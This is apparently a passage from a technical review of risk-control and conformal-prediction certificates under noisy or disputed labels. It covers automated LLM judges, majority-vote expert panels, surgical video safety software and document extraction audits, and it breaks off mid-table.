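*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies risk control to language models that pick the better of two answers. An error is a choice that differs from the human preference. These judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so SCOPE presents each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. It then computes the entropy of the average, which is highest when the judge is evenly split, and accepts the judgement if the entropy is low enough.

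To set the threshold, SCOPE adds $1-\alpha$ for every accepted error in the calibration set, subtracts $\alpha$ for every accepted correct judgement, and requires a total of at most −1. For $x$ errors among $k$ accepted judgements, this means

$$x\le \alpha k-1 .$$

With a 10% target, 500 accepted judgements may include 49 errors. SCOPE uses the loosest threshold that meets this condition.

Badshah and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they claim that the error rate among accepted judgements is then at most α, averaged over calibration sets. Their proof treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration examples even after the threshold has been fitted to those examples alone. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a counterexample for a similar rule, which accepts nothing unless a calibration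 sample passes. If 40% of outputs are wrong whatever their score, a sample of 20 will very occasionally contain no errors. That sample passes a 20% error target, so the rule accepts outputs, 40% of which are wrong.

The same reasoning shows that SCOPE's guarantee does not hold. Suppose a judge is wrong 25% of the time and its entropy does not predict when. In 5.6% of calibration sets, the ten judgements with the lowest entropy will all be correct, and ten correct judgements are enough to pass a 10% target. Each judgement SCOPE accepts from this judge still has a 25% chance of being wrong. Real entropy scores do help predict errors, and without flips the measured error rates averaged 9.8% to 10.0%, so the flaw had little effect on these benchmarks.

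The noise test covered four judges (three Qwen models and Llama-3.1-70B) on three human-preference benchmarks: MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. Badshah and colleagues used 2,000 comparisons from each benchmark, half of them for calibration, and averaged the results over 500 random splits. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the twelve judge-benchmark pairs, with a 10% target.

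| Calibration labels flipped | Errors among accepted judgements | Judgements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8–10.0% | 24.8–98.2% |
| 5% | 4.6–5.6% | 5.9–81.6% |
| 10% | 0.3–2.2% | 1.0–19.5% |
| 15% | 0–0.8% | 0–1.9% |
| 20% | 0–0.4% | 0–0.4% |

The test labels are clean only in that nobody flipped them. They are crowdsourced preferences from Chatbot Arena, and people can reasonably disagree about them, so even the first row contains an unknown amount of label noise.

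### Why uniform flips make the system cautious

These results follow almost entirely from the apparent-risk formula. Most accepted outputs are correct, so most random flips turn correct outputs into apparent errors. (If a flip on ARC Challenge replaces the answer key with one of the other three options, the imbalance is larger, because changing the key turns every correct answer into an error but makes a wrong answer correct only a third of the time.) With 5% flips, a system needs a true error rate of at most 5.6% to appear to meet a 10% target. In SCOPE's test, the measured rate was between 5.3% and 5.6% for nine of the twelve pairs.

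A stricter threshold removes real errors but doesn't change the share of labels that are flipped. When 10% of labels are flipped, even a flawless judge has a declared error rate of 10%. A threshold can then pass only if the accepted outputs happen to have unusually few flipped labels, which hardly ever happens when the flip rate is 15% or 20%.

The very low error rates in the bottom rows are weak evidence of accuracy, because a split in which the system accepts nothing appears to count as having no errors. For the smallest Qwen judge on MT-Bench, flipping 10% of the calibration labels gave an average error rate of 2.0% and an average acceptance rate of 1.5%. If four in five splits accepted nothing, the remaining splits would average a 10% error rate.

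Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) ran the third test in *IntroConformal*, using a model that describes photographs. Their method breaks each description into single claims, drops those with low scores, and limits the average share of false claims among the rest. They calibrated on 400 images and averaged the results over 20 random draws of the label flips. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 15%, the average share of false claims on test images fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, while the share of descriptions that lost every claim rose from 25% to 77%.

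Unlike SCOPE, this method still kept at least one claim for 23% of images at a flip rate of 15%, although each threshold had to pass at 10%. It could do so because its average loss includes descriptions with no claims left, which count as zero, so emptying some descriptions makes up for the flips in others. The researchers treated labels from GPT-4o, a language model, as true, so the test measured agreement with an automated judge.

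Arithmetic alone can't predict how many fewer answers will be accepted when labels are noisy, because that depends on how well the score separates right from wrong. On MT-Bench, flipping 5% of the calibration labels reduced the share of accepted judgements from 51% to 47% with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and from 55% to 15% with the much larger Llama judge. This reduction is the most useful thing the experiments measure, but an operator with clean labels could get nearly the same estimate without flipping any, by setting the target to 5.6% and counting the accepted outputs.

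### The same number of wrong labels, all of them missed harms

Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that systematic label errors, unlike random flips, could make the threshold too permissive. For example, suppose an operator has 2,000 calibration outputs, 250 of them harmful, and sets a 10% target with δ at 5%. The operator tests four thresholds with the binomial bound, from strict to loose, and stops at the first failure.

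If 5% of the labels flip at random, about 100 are wrong, with an average of 12.5 missed harms and 87.5 false alarms. If a different evaluator also gets 100 labels wrong, but all are missed harms spread evenly over the harmful outputs, its miss rate is 40% and its false-alarm rate is zero.

| Outputs accepted | Harmful labels allowed | Truly harmful | Labelled harmful after random flips | Labelled harmful when all wrong labels are missed harms |
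|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 38 | 10 (2.0%) | 34 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 40 (4.0%) | 86 | 24 |
| 1,500 | 130 | 110 (7.3%) | 174 | 66 |
| 2,000 | 177 | 250 (12.5%) | 325 | 150 |

With correct labels, the first three thresholds pass, and the system accepts 1,500 outputs with a harm rate of 7.3%. With random flips, only the strictest threshold passes, and the harm rate is 2%. When the evaluator misses harms instead, all four thresholds pass. The system then releases every output, and 12.5% of them are harmful, although the bound on the declared risk is about 8.5%. Missing 73 harms, fewer than 4% of the labels, would have been enough for all four thresholds to pass.

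The labels are 95% accurate in both cases, so an operator who knows only how many are wrong can't tell whether the system will be too cautious or too lax. The operator gets no warning either, because a better model would also produce a low declared risk and a high acceptance rate.

This makes some of the flip studies' conclusions too favorable. Salem and colleagues favor a system that fails loudly, by withholding too much, over one that fails silently. Badshah and colleagues write that SCOPE "does not silently violate the risk constraint under realistic label imperfection". Both descriptions fit uniform flips, but neither study tests the disputed assumption that uniform flips are realistic.

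One-sided errors could plausibly arise in SCOPE's own application. Badshah and colleagues list a preference for long answers among the known biases of automated judges, and asking the judge about each pair in both orders corrects only for position bias. If the people who label the calibration set also favour longer answers, they will sometimes endorse the judge's mistakes, and calibration will count those mistakes as correct judgements. The judge is also likely to make these mistakes with high confidence, because it favours the longer answer in either order, so a stricter threshold may not remove them.

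### Tests with other kinds of noise

Einbinder and colleagues showed in their ten-class simulation that label flips chosen to match the model's mistakes push coverage below its target. *LWCal* (2026) compares random flips with missed positives more directly, but its purpose is to adjust a classifier's predicted probabilities on tabular data using noisy calibration labels, and it issues no certificate.

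Under random flips, the adjustment reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.191 to 0.080. Under missed positives, the gap fell only from 0.185 to 0.146, and the log loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily, worsened from 0.428 to 0.450. This happened because missed positives lower the share of positive cases in the calibration labels, and the adjustment learns from that false share. A more cautious variant, which backs off when the labels seem to contradict the model too often, brought the log loss down to 0.410. A correction that works well against random flips can therefore do harm when the errors all go in one direction, so a random-flip test alone is not enough to choose one.

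Natural label errors don't always make calibration less safe. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) tested label cleaning on a dataset with no artificial noise, using calibration sets of 500 to 9,500 examples. Cleaning made the prediction sets smaller at every calibration set size, so the original errors had apparently made them larger than necessary. For numerical labels, *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) reports that random noise in the calibration labels alone makes intervals too wide. We can't infer much from either result about harm labels, where the dangerous errors are missed harms.

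Label errors that depend on the output are harder to simulate. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) offers another correction for class-dependent noise, but like the method of Sesia and colleagues, it does not cover errors that depend on the input. To test such errors, an experimenter would have to flip labels more often on subtle outputs than on blatant ones. That requires knowing which outputs are hard to judge, and the usual evidence is disagreement among the people judging them.

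## Studies with expert panels that disagree

When several people label the same case, dataset builders usually keep the majority answer and discard the individual votes. ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, and MultiNLI, a standard test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, both use majority labels. A certificate calibrated on such labels limits how often the system goes against the majority. That is enough where raters agree, but a majority label doesn't record how much raters disagreed.

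Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured how calibrating on labels chosen by vote affects prediction sets. They started with an artificial problem in which points on a plane belong to three overlapping classes. They had built the classes themselves, so they knew the exact probability of each class at every point. For each point, they drew a true label from those probabilities and recorded the most likely class, which is the label a large panel would vote for. They then calibrated a small neural network on the voted labels with a 95% target. The prediction sets contained the voted label 95% of the time but the true label much less often.

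A simple example shows why. Suppose the class is certain at 60% of the points, the three classes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at the other 40%, and the model predicts these probabilities correctly. A label's score is the model's probability for it, so higher scores mean a better fit. The voted labels score 1 at the clear points and 0.5 at the ambiguous ones. With a 90% target, calibration therefore sets the cutoff at 0.5, and every set contains a single label. That label is always the voted one, but it is the true one only 80% of the time.

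Einbinder and colleagues found that noisy labels usually made prediction sets too large, but they treated the majority vote as the truth and a single annotator's label as the noisy version. If the truth itself is uncertain, the vote is the distorted label. It makes labels look more predictable than they are, which pushes the error in the unsafe direction, toward sets that are too small.

### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

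Stutz and colleagues' remedy is to calibrate on labels drawn at random from the panel's opinions:

1. For each of the $n$ calibration cases, turn the annotations into a probability for each class. The simplest choice is the share of raters who picked it.
2. Draw $m$ labels for each case from these probabilities.
3. Score all $mn$ labels and set the cutoff τ at the $(\lfloor \alpha m(n+1)\rfloor-m+1)$-th smallest score.
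4. For a new case, return every label that scores at least τ.

With 200 cases, ten draws each and a 10% target, the cutoff is the 192nd smallest of 2,000 scores. In the example above, 8% of the drawn labels score 0.2 and another 12% score 0.3, so the cutoff falls to 0.3. The sets then contain two labels at the ambiguous points and cover the true label 92% of the time.

With one label drawn per case, the usual coverage guarantee of $1-\alpha$ holds, because the drawn labels are exchangeable with a label drawn in the same way for the new case. The result varies with the labels drawn, and more draws per case make it more stable but weaken the guarantee. Each round of draws gives a valid p-value for the new label, but all rounds share the same cases, so the p-values are dependent and their average is only valid after doubling. The proven coverage therefore drops to $1-2\alpha$, although measured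 coverage stayed close to $1-\alpha$. A second version sets aside part of the calibration data to estimate the distribution of the averaged p-values. It guarantees coverage of $(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ limits the chance that this estimate is too far off.

The main test used 1,949 cases of skin disease, with 419 possible conditions. For each case, several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they found plausible, with ties allowed. A condition got a weight of 1 from each dermatologist who ranked it first and ½ from each who ranked it second, and tied conditions shared the weight of their rank. Stutz and colleagues added up these weights and rescaled them into probabilities.

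They set a target of 73%, close to the share of cases in which the classifier's three best guesses included the panel's top condition. After calibration on the top condition alone, the sets covered only 62% of the experts' probability on average. Monte Carlo calibration with ten draws reached 73%, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. Because the target is so low, the proven minimum coverage with ten draws is only 46%. In one example, the set calibrated on the top condition alone left out melanoma, although experts had listed it.

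The guarantee still concerns a declared loss. It covers the labels this kind of panel would give when their rankings are combined this way, and weighting second choices differently would change the result. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee coverage of the patient's actual condition without data that record it.

### Majority votes on harm

Voting has the same effect on yes-or-no harm labels. Suppose a system has accepted 1,000 outputs. No expert would object to 900 of them, and 40% of experts would object to each of the other 100. On average, a randomly chosen expert objects to 4% of the outputs. Under a majority vote of three, the declared risk is 3.5%, and with a very large panel it falls to almost zero. Adding raters here removes more of the minority's objections from the declared loss, even though it normally improves labels.

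Voting raises the declared loss for outputs that most experts consider harmful. A reasonably good system accepts few of them, so voting will usually lower the declared risk overall.

An operator may also want to know how divided experts would be about a new case. Credal-set predictors return a set of label distributions, for example every split of opinion between 70% and 90% in favour. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) train a model to predict how annotators will divide. They measure how far its predictions are from the actual divisions on the calibration set, then return every distribution within a calibrated distance of the prediction. The set contains the annotators' distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Average coverage met its target on 3,113 ambiguous sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. With few annotators, the observed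 split is a noisy estimate of the true one, and a guarantee for the true split requires a limit on that noise. How to choose the limit is an open problem. In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) convert such a set into labels by finding the smallest group of labels with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ under every distribution in the set. The group contains the true label with probability at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$, or about 90% with both at 5%. Their algorithm checks every group of labels, which is only practical with few classes, and their main experiments used three.

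### Three raters from a pool of twenty

These methods return sets of labels or distributions, but an operator often needs a single decision on whether to act. A study of surgical videos examined how disagreement within a panel affects such decisions. The most feared complication of keyhole gallbladder removal is bile duct injury, which usually happens because the surgeon mistakes one structure for another. Guidelines therefore recommend that surgeons establish the "critical view of safety" before they clip anything. This view has three criteria: the triangle beside the gallbladder is free of fat and fibrous tissue, the lower third of the gallbladder is separated from the tissue behind it, and exactly two structures enter the gallbladder.

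Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied software that watches the video before the surgeon places the first clip and either confirms the view or asks the surgeon to check again. They used 1,000 90-second videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Three experts from a pool of twenty rated each video. A video counts as sufficient if a majority of its raters marked each criterion as met. Confirming an insufficient video is a false confirmation.

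Of the 700 videos available for development, 495 were insufficient. Xiang and colleagues call 135 of these disputed because one rater marked all three criteria as met. No rater did so for the other 360, which they call clear.

The standard approach is to choose a threshold that confirms at most 10% of insufficient videos on average. On the development videos, the rate was almost exactly 10%, but it was 17% to 21% for disputed videos, depending on the software, and only 6% to 8% for clear ones.

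To explain this, Xiang and colleagues assume that each video has some number $Q$ of experts, out of the pool of 20, who would pass it. If the three raters are a random draw, the number $V$ who pass it has the distribution

$$\mathbb P(V=v\mid Q)=\binom{Q}{v}\binom{20-Q}{3-v}\Big/\binom{20}{3}.$$

The table applies this formula to an invented set of 969 videos.

| Experts who would pass the video | Videos | Sufficient (2 or 3 votes) | Disputed (1 vote) | Clear (no votes) |
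|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 570 | 9 | 153 | 408 |
| 8 of 20 | 285 | 98 | 132 | 55 |
| 14 of 20 | 114 | 91 | 21 | 2 |
| Total | 969 | 198 | 306 | 465 |

Suppose the software is given the number of experts who would pass each video, and may falsely confirm up to 10% of the 771 insufficient ones. To confirm as many sufficient videos as possible, it should start with the videos that 14 experts would pass, which give 91 correct confirmations and 23 false ones. The rest of the 10% allowance lets it confirm about 29% of the videos that 8 experts would pass. In total, it confirms 60% of the sufficient videos, 19% of the disputed insufficient ones and 4% of the clearly insufficient ones.

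The disputed videos have the worst results because the best videos to confirm are those with the most expert support, and when a panel rejects one of these, one rater has usually dissented. Among insufficient videos, the disputed share rises from 27% to 71% to 91% down the table. Xiang and colleagues prove that this happens for any distribution of expert opinion. Among rules that use only the video and have the same average false-confirmation rate, the one that confirms the largest number of sufficient videos also confirms the largest number of disputed ones.

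It is hardly surprising that disputed videos attract errors, since they are the insufficient videos that look most like sufficient ones. The more useful result is that better recognition doesn't help. Xiang and colleagues model the software's score as an increasing function of $Q$ plus random noise. As the noise shrinks, the software confirms more sufficient videos, fewer clear ones and more disputed ones. Part of this is bookkeeping. If π is the disputed share of insufficient videos, then

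$$\text{overall rate}=\pi\times\text{disputed rate}+(1-\pi)\times\text{clear rate}.$$

If the share of disputed cases, π, is 27% and the overall rate is fixed at 10%, halving the rate on clear cases from 6% to 3% raises the rate on disputed cases from 21% to 29%.

The evidence that real software behaves this way is weaker than the proof. Across eleven versions of the software, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But all eleven were tested on the same videos, and the correlation's 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.92. When two versions were compared on the later test videos, the less accurate one confirmed 12 disputed videos and the more accurate one confirmed 8. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only compares a score with a noisier version of itself.

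### A limit for every group

Xiang and colleagues instead certify the disputed videos separately. Their software scores the video every second, takes the lowest of the last three scores to ignore momentary spikes, and confirms the view once this value reaches a threshold. A false confirmation therefore occurs when this value reaches the threshold at any point in an insufficient video.

The certified rule limits several error rates at once. It covers false confirmations among all insufficient videos, among disputed ones, and among the insufficient videos from each of three equipment vendors and three countries. It also covers premature confirmations, which are confirmations of a sufficient video before its raters had seen all three criteria met.

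The algorithm goes through candidate thresholds from strict to permissive. At each threshold τ it counts the errors $N_g(\tau)$ among the $n_g$ calibration videos in each group $g$ and computes

$$p_g(\tau)=\mathbb P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n_g,\alpha)\le N_g(\tau)\big),$$

the probability of so few errors if the group's true rate were α. The threshold passes if the largest of these p-values is at most δ. The algorithm stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified rate is then at most α.

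This is a form of Learn then Test, but it needs no correction for the number of thresholds or groups. None of these error rates can rise as the threshold gets stricter, although selective risk can. One group therefore needs the strictest threshold, and any threshold that is safe for it is safe for all the others. The procedure fails only if that group passes the test at an unsafe threshold, which happens with probability at most δ.

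The rule applies the same threshold to every video and uses the panel's votes only during calibration. It can therefore be used in the operating theatre, where nobody can know whether a panel would split over the current video.

However, the calibration set must contain enough disputed videos. The best possible result for a group is no errors, which gives a p-value of $(1-\alpha)^{n_g}$. The group can therefore pass only if

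$$n_g\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)} .$$

With α and δ both at 10%, each certified group needs at least 22 videos. Keeping δ at 10%, the minimum rises to 45 videos for an α of 5% and 230 for an α of 1%. If any group falls below the minimum, the software never confirms anything. A second public dataset, Endoscapes2023, has only 20 disputed development videos, so it can't support a 10% target.

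These minimums apply to a group with no errors. With 135 disputed videos, the rule allows eight false confirmations, or 6%. If disputed videos are as common as in the development data, an operator would need about 1,200 labelled videos to find 230 disputed ones. A dataset that keeps only the majority label can't support such a limit, because it doesn't show which videos were disputed.

Xiang and colleagues also tried less drastic remedies on the development videos. With a high-probability guarantee for the overall rate, 17% to 18% of disputed videos still got through, so the problem lies in controlling an average, even with a stronger guarantee. They then reweighted the loss so that a false confirmation counted 5 or 11 times as much for a disputed video as for a clear one. The rate for disputed videos was still 16% to 19%, because the loss remained a single average.

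Calibrating each group separately, but only for its expected error rate, brought the disputed rate down to about 10% for the main version of the software and reduced sensitivity less than the certified rule did. But when Xiang and colleagues resampled the calibration data, this approach broke at least one limit in 19% to 32% of the samples, depending on the software, compared with under 2% for the certified rule.

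### The test on 300 new videos

Before downloading the labels of the 300 test videos, Xiang and colleagues fixed their software, thresholds and planned analyses, and recorded digital fingerprints of the files. (No outside party holds a timestamp for them.) They then ran the test once. For the main version of the software, with α and δ at 10%, the results were:

| | Standard rule | Certified rule |
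|---|---|---|
| Insufficient videos confirmed | 25 of 238 (10.5%) | 7 of 238 (2.9%) |
| Disputed videos confirmed | 8 of 39 (20.5%) | 2 of 39 (5.1%) |
| Clear videos confirmed | 17 of 199 (8.5%) | 5 of 199 (2.5%) |
| Sufficient videos confirmed too early | 7 of 62 (11.3%) | 2 of 62 (3.2%) |
| Sufficient videos confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |

The standard rule met its target on average but wrongly confirmed disputed videos at twice the target rate. If the true rate for disputed videos were 10%, a result this high would occur 3.7% of the time. According to the panel's majority, all eight disputed videos that the rule wrongly confirmed failed an important criterion. In five, the panel did not see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder, the criterion most closely tied to mistaken anatomy. In the other three, the triangle was not clear.

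The certified rule's result is consistent with the 10% limit but doesn't establish that the rule meets it, because the one-sided 95% upper bound on its disputed rate is 15.3%. Even if the true rate were 20%, the planned test would have detected the violation only 38% of the time.

A major drawback of this protection is that the software now stays silent for nine in ten sufficient videos. Calibrating each group for its expected error rate also led to 2 false confirmations among the 39 disputed videos, but it confirmed 11 sufficient videos on time instead of 6. Xiang and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the test labels. With a second version of the software, calibrating for the expected error rate confirmed 6 of the 39 disputed videos, while the certified rule confirmed 3.

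The 10% limit applies to the share of insufficient videos that the software confirms. A surgeon could easily misread it as a limit on the share of confirmations that are wrong (the selective risk), which is what a surgeon who sees a confirmation wants to know. Under the certified rule, 7 of the 15 confirmations were wrong, about the same share as under the standard rule (25 of 54). On the development videos, Xiang and colleagues could not certify any threshold for a selective risk of 30% or less.

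### Whether a disputed confirmation is a mistake

Xiang and colleagues discuss the objection that a panel of three is a noisy sample of expert opinion. If 14 of 20 experts would pass a video, three raters chosen at random would still reject it 20% of the time. Software that confirms the video agrees with most experts, but the certified rule penalises it when the panel happens to reject the video. In the invented example, 23 of the 77 false confirmations are of this kind.

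They reply that the panel is independent of the software, and that a hospital would also use an independent panel to audit a confirmation. That is a reasonable way to define an audit failure, but a different panel might well reach a different verdict. They fitted a model to the votes and estimate that a new panel would reject 57% of the disputed videos that the standard rule confirms when it uses software about as accurate as theirs.

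Xiang and colleagues also show that the concentration of errors doesn't depend on that model. Many distributions of expert opinion would produce the same votes, because three votes per video are only enough to determine a few of a distribution's broad features. They searched all distributions that reproduce the development votes exactly. In every case, software with perfect knowledge of expert opinion and a 10% average rate would confirm between 17% and 31% of disputed videos. This shows that errors concentrate on disputed videos, but it doesn't answer the objection, because someone can accept that and still question whether they are errors.

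Their remaining reply addresses that question directly, but it relies on the fitted model. In the model, when the software has realistic accuracy, 56% of the disputed videos that the standard rule confirms are ones that most of the expert pool would reject. With perfect software, this falls to 23%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the problem with current software is mostly safety, and that as software improves, the problem would become overriding a large minority of experts. They consider both unacceptable in a safety check.

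The model estimates that most experts would reject 77% of all disputed videos, but from the votes alone that share could be anywhere from 38% to 100%. Even this range assumes that the observed vote shares are exact. The reply is plausible, but settling the question would take larger panels.

Larger panels would also show how much of the lost sensitivity better software could recover. Judging by the test votes, perfect software held to a 10% rate on disputed videos could confirm between 39% and 81% of sufficient ones. The main version of the software confirmed 24% at its best threshold, so even the low end of that range would be an improvement.

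A panel can also err in the other direction, by calling a video sufficient when most experts would not, and the certified rule does not protect against this. In the invented example, only 8 of 20 experts would call the videos in the middle group sufficient, yet panels call 98 of those 285 sufficient. The software confirms about 28 of these 98, and each counts as a success. If the standard were the majority of all 20 experts, the software would have made 82 mistakes rather than 77, including these 28.

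### Limits of the surgical evidence

The study is a preprint, and its central comparison uses 39 disputed videos. Xiang and colleagues had expected 58, but disputed videos made up 16% of the insufficient ones in the test set, down from 27% in the development set. A change in proportions alone wouldn't affect the error rate among disputed videos, but it does show that the two sets differ, contrary to the guarantee's assumption.

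The guarantee also assumes that videos are independent, but videos from one hospital may resemble each other. When Xiang and colleagues resampled whole countries to allow for this, the 95% interval for the standard rule's disputed rate ran from 6.7% to 33.3%, which includes the 10% target. The evidence that the standard rule breaks the limit on new videos is therefore weaker than the single p-value suggests. The development results, which include more disputed videos, also suggest that it breaks the limit. In those results, on vendors and countries left out of calibration, the certified rule confirmed disputed videos in about 5% of cases, compared with 21% for the standard rule.

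The theory assumes that panels are random draws, but the organisers of the original dataset assigned raters with an automated system that they don't describe as random. Endoscapes2023 also provides little independent support for the theory, because a single lenient annotator accounts for 18 of its 20 disputed videos.

No dataset of these videos records whether the patient's bile duct was injured. Xiang and colleagues don't claim that disputed videos show more dangerous anatomy, and no surgeon used the software in the study. The test therefore can't show whether the certified rule would prevent injuries, or whether surgeons would heed software that rarely confirms anything.

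## Comparisons of automated judges with human labels

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so many operators use an automated judge instead. The judge can have two roles in a risk certificate. It can be the evaluator, whose verdicts serve as calibration labels for another system, and the judge's verdicts then define the declared loss. It can also be the certified system, which gives a verdict when its confidence is high and abstains otherwise. In that case, people supply the calibration labels, and the declared loss is the judge's disagreement with them.

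The roles differ most when the judge makes a convincing mistake. The mistake counts as an error if people label the calibration set, but it is treated as the correct label if the judge does the labeling.

### Certifying agreement with people

SCOPE, the method in one of the label-flipping experiments, certifies judges against human preferences. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had already done so for judges that pick the better of two answers. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration set, they guarantee that

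$$\mathbb P\big(\text{judge's choice}=\text{human choice}\mid \text{confidence}\ge\lambda\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The method chooses λ by testing thresholds from strict to permissive with the binomial bound. To save money, it uses three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, a small model, judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if needed, to GPT-4. The system abstains if none of the three is confident enough.

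The number of abstentions depends on how well confidence predicts agreement. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, GPT-4's probabilities differed from its actual rate of agreement by 21.7 points on average. Jung and colleagues showed the model sample preferences from five annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaged the five results. This cut the gap to 9.5 points. Examples with randomly assigned preferences cut it to 11.3, so most of the improvement had little to do with the annotators' actual preferences.

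The table gives results over 1,000 random splits with δ at 10%, for summaries of online posts (TL;DR) and for conversations from Chatbot Arena.

| | TL;DR, 90% agreement target: verdicts given | Splits that met it | Chatbot Arena, 85% target: verdicts given | Splits that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold tuned without a test | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
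| Certified cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The certificate therefore delivers what it promises, at almost no cost in verdicts compared with tuning. It also held up when the calibration and test pairs came from different chatbots. (That isn't assured in general. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* argues that existing corrections for such shifts can fail on text because they try to match too much of it, and proposes matching only features that explain the judge's errors.)

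The meaning of "human choice" varies by dataset. For the summaries it is the majority view of several annotators, and for Chatbot Arena it is one person's preference. Jung and colleagues collected three to five further opinions on arena pairs. On average, 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority on pairs the cascade judged, and 81.5% on pairs where it abstained. It's reassuring that the cascade abstains on the more contested pairs, but even a judge that always matched the majority would disagree with about one annotator in ten on the pairs the cascade judged.

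An operator may want to combine the two roles by certifying a judge against people and then using its verdicts to calibrate another system. The error limits from the two steps add up. If the judge disagrees with people on 10% of its verdicts, and every disagreement is a missed harm, a system with a declared risk of 10% can have a harm rate of 20%, assuming it accepts everything the judge labelled. If it accepts only half, and all of the judge's mistakes fall in that half, the harm rate can reach 30% at the same declared risk.

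### When a program supplies the "human" label

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) certifies judges of factual answers. The judge sees a question and a candidate answer, but no reference answer. If it is confident from memory, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise the judge gets three web search results and judges again, and if it is still unsure, it abstains. Calibration sets one threshold for each step.

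Judges give far more verdicts when they can search. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a 20% error target gave a verdict on 7% of answers without search and 82% with it. The researchers repeated the searches about three months later for two of their four datasets. Many of the pages had changed, but the average error rate stayed below the target.

The method section describes calibration data with human labels, but the formal definition also allows an answer to be labeled correct if its similarity to the reference answer passes a cutoff. Every experiment uses automatic labels, which come from exact match, word overlap of at least 0.5, or Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that compares the answer with the reference. The main results rely on Qwen2.5-7B. The certificate therefore limits how often the judge disagrees with another automated judge that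 can see the reference answer.

The choice of label changes the result enormously. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on NQ-Open, the share of answers that got a verdict was:

| Error target | Exact match | Word overlap | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| 20% | 11% | 0% | 81% |
| 25% | 69% | 45% | 99% |

The average error rate stayed within the target in all nine cells, under each cell's own definition of an error. Badshah and colleagues explain that string matching rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, which makes the judge look worse than it is. That is surely part of the explanation, but a lenient evaluator that accepted the same wrong answers as the judge would also raise the share of verdicts. Three of the four judges belong to the same model family as the evaluator. Telling the two explanations apart would require reading a sample of the answers.

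The proof also has a gap, because it covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the main procedure searches all pairs for the one that accepts the most. With 1,000 calibration answers, there can be a million pairs. Correcting for that many raises the number of error-free verdicts needed to certify a 10% target from 29 to 160. Badshah and colleagues report a corrected version separately, but their main results omit the correction.

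### An audit of labels on receipts

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) checks automatic labels against human judgment. Its system uses a language model to extract fields such as prices from scanned documents, and either accepts each field or sends it to a person. The main test covers 13,859 fields from 800 receipts. An automatic rule compares each field with a reference value, using a numeric, exact or looser match depending on the type of field. Only 49% of the fields were correct by this rule.

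Three annotators who could not see the automatic labels rechecked 149 fields that the system had accepted at a 10% target. They found two errors, or 1.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 4.8%. Gurram attributes the wide gap between the 1.3% error rate and the 10% target to pessimistic automatic labels. Of the receipt fields automatically labeled as errors, 21% were correct, and the audit found no wrong field that had been labeled as correct.

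The 21% figure can't account for the whole margin, though. The automatic labels marked between 9% and 10% of accepted fields as wrong, which would be about 14 of the 149. If the sample is typical, about 12 of those 14 error marks (86%) were false alarms. The acceptance score presumably explains this, since an error mark on a field that scores well is more likely than most to be a labelling mistake. The evaluator's error rates among accepted outputs can thus differ greatly from its overall rates in the safe direction as well.

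The result is encouraging for receipts, but finding no missed errors in 149 fields is compatible with a hidden-harm share of up to 2%. The audited setting also controls risk only on average, and risk measured with the automatic labels exceeded 10% in 45% of the random splits. The annotators checked no free text, where the labels are much less reliable.

For free text there is only a comparison of two automatic rules, strict exact match and the looser rule that depends on the field type. They agreed on 92.1% of receipt fields and 76.7% of fields from scanned forms, which contain more free text. Gurram also gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

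$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rule kept its own share of "correct" labels but assigned them at random. Kappa was 0.78 for receipts and 0.09 for forms. No person took part in either comparison, so these figures measure how much correctness depends on the scoring rule. On the forms, switching rules could change the declared risk by up to 23 points.

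### What kappa can tell about a certificate

Kappa between a judge and human raters does not show the direction of the judge's errors, which is the most important fact for a certificate. Researchers still often report a high kappa as evidence that the judge can replace the raters. The formula treats both raters alike, so swapping them leaves kappa unchanged. In the table, the left column repeats the evaluator from the earlier example with 1,000 accepted outputs, and the right column exchanges its misses and false alarms.

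| | Mostly misses | Mostly false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, labelled harmful | 71 | 71 |
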